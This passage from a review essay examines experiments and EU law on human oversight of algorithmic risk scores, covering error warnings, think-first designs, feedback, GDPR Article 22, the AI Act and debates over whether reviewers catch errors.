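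*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Participants classified invented tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or more light cells, with suggestions from an AI system that made systematic mistakes. In the first experiment, with 175 people, one group read that the system was wrong 20 percent of the time and another that it was right 80 percent of the time. The statements are equivalent, but people who read about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions.

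In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about errors and bias made participants less likely to repeat the system's bias in 25 further classifications they made without the system. In the third, with 243 people, the warning again gave some protection, but people who had the system's help still made more errors than people who worked alone.

The warnings probably worked better here because participants could see the mistakes. They knew the rule for classifying a sample and could check a suspect answer by looking at the cells again. In a bail case, the file may contain nothing that distinguishes a defendant who will reoffend from others with the same record. The call screeners in Allegheny County were more like Vicente and Matute's participants, since they could open the family's records and find what the software had missed.

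### Telling people to check, and telling them they are responsible

Hiring falls between these cases, because a recruiter can check whether an applicant has the required degree but not how well she will perform. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, but for each job it overrated two who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Participants could find these errors by opening the applicants' profiles.

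One group received only basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third read that European data protection law required them to check, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
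| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Participants' rating of their own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

People who had read the warning opened almost twice as many detailed pages as those given basic instructions, and thought more highly of their own decisions. However, they did not choose significantly more of the right applicants. If this result is typical, a warning could make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

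But the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because each group had only about 30 people and those with basic instructions already made more than four in five choices correctly. Participants who opened more pages chose better applicants, which suggests that checking helps, although careful people may both check more and choose better.

The reminder about responsibility had no significant effect on checking, even though participants who received it said they felt more responsible. This is some evidence against the idea that people will examine a score more closely if they have to answer for the result. However, explaining a choice to a researcher is a mild threat compared with a lawsuit or a newspaper story.

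Kupfer and colleagues also varied the display. Some participants saw a single percentage for each applicant, and others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Both groups chose about equally well.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Explaining why a system gave someone a high score should make its mistakes easier to find. Biermann, Horton and Walter tested this in an online experiment in 2022. According to Walter's *Human Oversight Done Right* (2023), a simple explanation helped more participants recognise that an algorithm was biased, but their decisions did not improve on average, because a person who knows the advice is bad still has to find the right answer.

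Explanations can also increase overreliance. Vicente and Matute cite several studies in which this happened, perhaps because reasons make a wrong answer look carefully considered. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together. Explanations might still help with some scores. In Green and Chen's second experiment, the people who were given an explanation when judging borrowers were the only group to give more weight to better predictions.

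Another option is to show how certain the system is. Ibrahim and colleagues list such displays among the design features that affect overreliance. In the diet experiment described below, participants who saw the AI's stated confidence whenever it was uncertain did no better than those who saw only the AI's suggestion and an explanation.

A risk score already expresses uncertainty, if people read it correctly. The Douglas County teams had the probability of a child's removal on their screens but discussed only the score from 1 to 20. Adding a margin of error to a score that people misread may not help much.

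### Making people think first

Making people think before they see a score should help if they anchor on it or use it to avoid reading the file. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, participants had to click a button, give their own answer, or wait 30 seconds. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a picture of a meal and replace it. The simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75 percent of questions.

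The analysis covers 199 people. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. Its last row is calculated from the other figures.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
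| Right ingredient when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Making people think first reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without its help. Compared with other AI users, their accuracy was 19 percentage points higher on questions the AI got wrong and about 5 points lower on questions it got right, apparently because they also rejected more of its correct suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI got three times as many questions right as wrong. With a gain and loss of this size, thinking first would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This break-even point is only a rough guide, because the 5-point loss could be due to chance.

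Participants would have chosen the right ingredient 75 percent of the time by copying every suggestion. They therefore followed too many wrong suggestions and too few suggestions overall, and a judge can make both mistakes with a risk score.

The benefit also depended on how much participants enjoyed demanding thought, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoyed it found the best replacement for the right ingredient 11 percent of the time if they had to think first, compared with 2 percent if they saw the suggestion at once. For the others, the figures were 6 and 3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A mandatory pause may therefore be least effective for the reviewers who most need it, those who don't enjoy demanding thought.

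In the first experiment in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged whether three defendants were guilty. For each defendant, they were given seven witness statements that all pointed towards the same verdict. Participants were less accurate when a supposed AI system gave them incorrect assessments, particularly when they saw these before making their own judgment.

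This is good evidence that the order matters when the advice contradicts plain evidence. It does not show that judging first improves decisions in general, because the advice was always wrong, so anything that made people ignore it would look like an improvement. Tests with real risk scores found little or no benefit. Seeing the score later improved predictions about defendants only slightly in Green and Chen's second experiment, and Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in accuracy.

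Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiment on RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the rating first and then press a button to confirm or change it. They reportedly change 3.2 percent of ratings. Only 18 percent of the prisoners whom RisCanvi rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, but officials don't see this figure when they use the system. Seeing the rating first may be one reason they change so few. But leaving a "high" rating in place could also be reasonable if 18 percent is well above the average, so the two figures alone don't show how much officials overrely on RisCanvi.

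### Practice with feedback

Biermann, Horton and Walter also tested feedback on past decisions, which worked better than explanations. Participants became better at recognising the algorithm's bias and made better decisions. Walter recommends feedback where the algorithm, the task, the kind of data and the decision-maker all stay the same.

Green and Chen found the opposite. People who learned the outcome after each defendant or borrower made worse predictions than people who saw the score without outcomes. One possible reason the findings conflict is that a biased algorithm repeats the same mistake, so people can learn to expect it. But a judge who sees a defendant with a 30 percent risk rearrested learns almost nothing about whether 30 percent was right.

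Training could avoid this by reporting outcomes for groups. A new judge might estimate how many of 100 past defendants with the same score were rearrested and then see the true number. She would learn what the score means without learning to overreact when one defendant's outcome is unexpected. None of the experiments described here has tested this kind of training. It would also require outcomes for the people whom past judges detained, which courts don't have.

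Trainers could also show staff the system's failures at the start. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail early followed it less afterwards. They add that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use a system, as Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were. Ordinary instruction does not guarantee understanding either. After three hours of training, some of Douglas County's workers did not know which records their score used.

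### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people in the European Union from decisions based "solely" on automated processing, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example when a person has given explicit consent, but even then they can demand that a human review the decision, and they can contest it.

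The word "solely" left a gap, since a bank could say that its employee made the decision. Yet Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many of the risks are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to grant a contract.

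The ruling makes reliance a legal question that is difficult to answer. A bank that automatically refuses everyone below a threshold clearly draws strongly on the score. But a loan officer who reads the whole file and usually agrees with the score may have reached the same view on her own. Counting how often she departs from the score would also let a bank appear independent by having staff overrule scores at random, which would make its decisions worse.

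An advantage of review on request over routine checks is that the affected person can supply new information. A reviewer who only rereads SCHUFA's data can hardly improve on the score, but an applicant may be able to show that a recorded debt belongs to someone else. But the right to request review does little for people who do not learn in time that a system has flagged them, as happened to many of those Michigan accused of fraud.

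Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires routine human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that assess people for credit, jobs and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, participants who read about possible errors were more aware of them but did not choose significantly better applicants. Vicente and Matute criticize current legislation for not specifying what adequate supervision involves or what skills overseers need.

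No one has yet seen how these duties work in practice. A 2026 amendment moved the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems such as credit and hiring scores, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) rejects required human review as a safeguard. Green, who wrote it and co-ran the experiments with defendants and borrowers, argues that such rules assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong, which they mostly can't. The rules then lend legitimacy to flawed tools, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the tool. The reviewer can also take the blame when something goes wrong.

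Walter agrees that people are often poor overseers but thinks that oversight can prevent harm in some settings. His main example is De-Arteaga and colleagues' finding that Allegheny County's screeners overruled many wrong scores. The experiment with admissions officers is also evidence that people can resist a score, although it could not show whether the officers recognised errors.

The first part of Green's argument is therefore too broad. It applies best where reviewers have no information beyond what the score already reflects, as in most of his own experiments. It also applies where an error is visible only across many cases. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, and Wilson and colleagues' participants largely adopted the racial preferences of the system they used.

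The second part is stronger, because a rule can give false reassurance whenever nobody has checked whether its reviewers catch errors, even if they sometimes do. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a secret scoring method partly because judges would read a warning about it. When Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warning five years later, it changed no bail decisions.

Green would accept human oversight where an agency can produce evidence that it works and the public has had a chance to review the plan, though Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. The two mainly disagree about how often agencies will be able to produce such evidence.

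### Testing the reviewers before relying on them

Walter proposes compulsory tests for every high-risk use. In the simplest version, an agency compares outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened if nobody had intervened. If the reviewers don't prevent harm, the agency would not be allowed to count on them as a safeguard. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine calls for randomised trials and says that an agency should not use a system in its current form if reviewers cannot correct its biases.

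A test should also include people deciding without the system, because reviewers may improve on a bad score and still do worse than they would without it. The Wisconsin trial allowed all three comparisons, though apparently for only one judge. The Colorado trial, with 4,681 children, shows that an agency can run such an experiment with real families.

Human review is harder to test when a system is accurate, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch. If 5 percent of results are wrong, 1,000 cases contain about 50 errors. If reviewers caught half of those, the estimated catch rate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. An agency could plant more errors, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

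Publishing error rates is cheaper. Fussey and Murray (2020), cited by Walter, found that British police assumed a facial recognition system could correctly identify suspects at three times its actual rate. Publishing the actual rate could correct such a large misconception. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's results suggest that telling decision-makers about low accuracy may change little by itself. But defendants, lawyers and the managers who buy a system could also use the figure, and a judge could cite it to defend overriding a score. If Vicente and Matute's result carries over to such scores, it would be most useful to state how often they are wrong. A report could say, for example, that 82 of 100 prisoners with a "high" rating from RisCanvi don't reoffend.

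The remaining option is to use no score, which makes sense if people decide better without it, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. In Dane County, where the score's recommendations produced more errors about reoffending than the judge's own decisions, the court would probably lose little accuracy by dropping it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, most judges did worse than the score, so removing it might lead to more missed court dates and arrests, or more people in jail.

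An agency could also withhold the score only in some cases, as McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person deciding. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than when they received advice in every case. To use such a system with a judge, a court would have to predict when she is likely to be wrong, which again requires knowing what the people she detained would have done if released.
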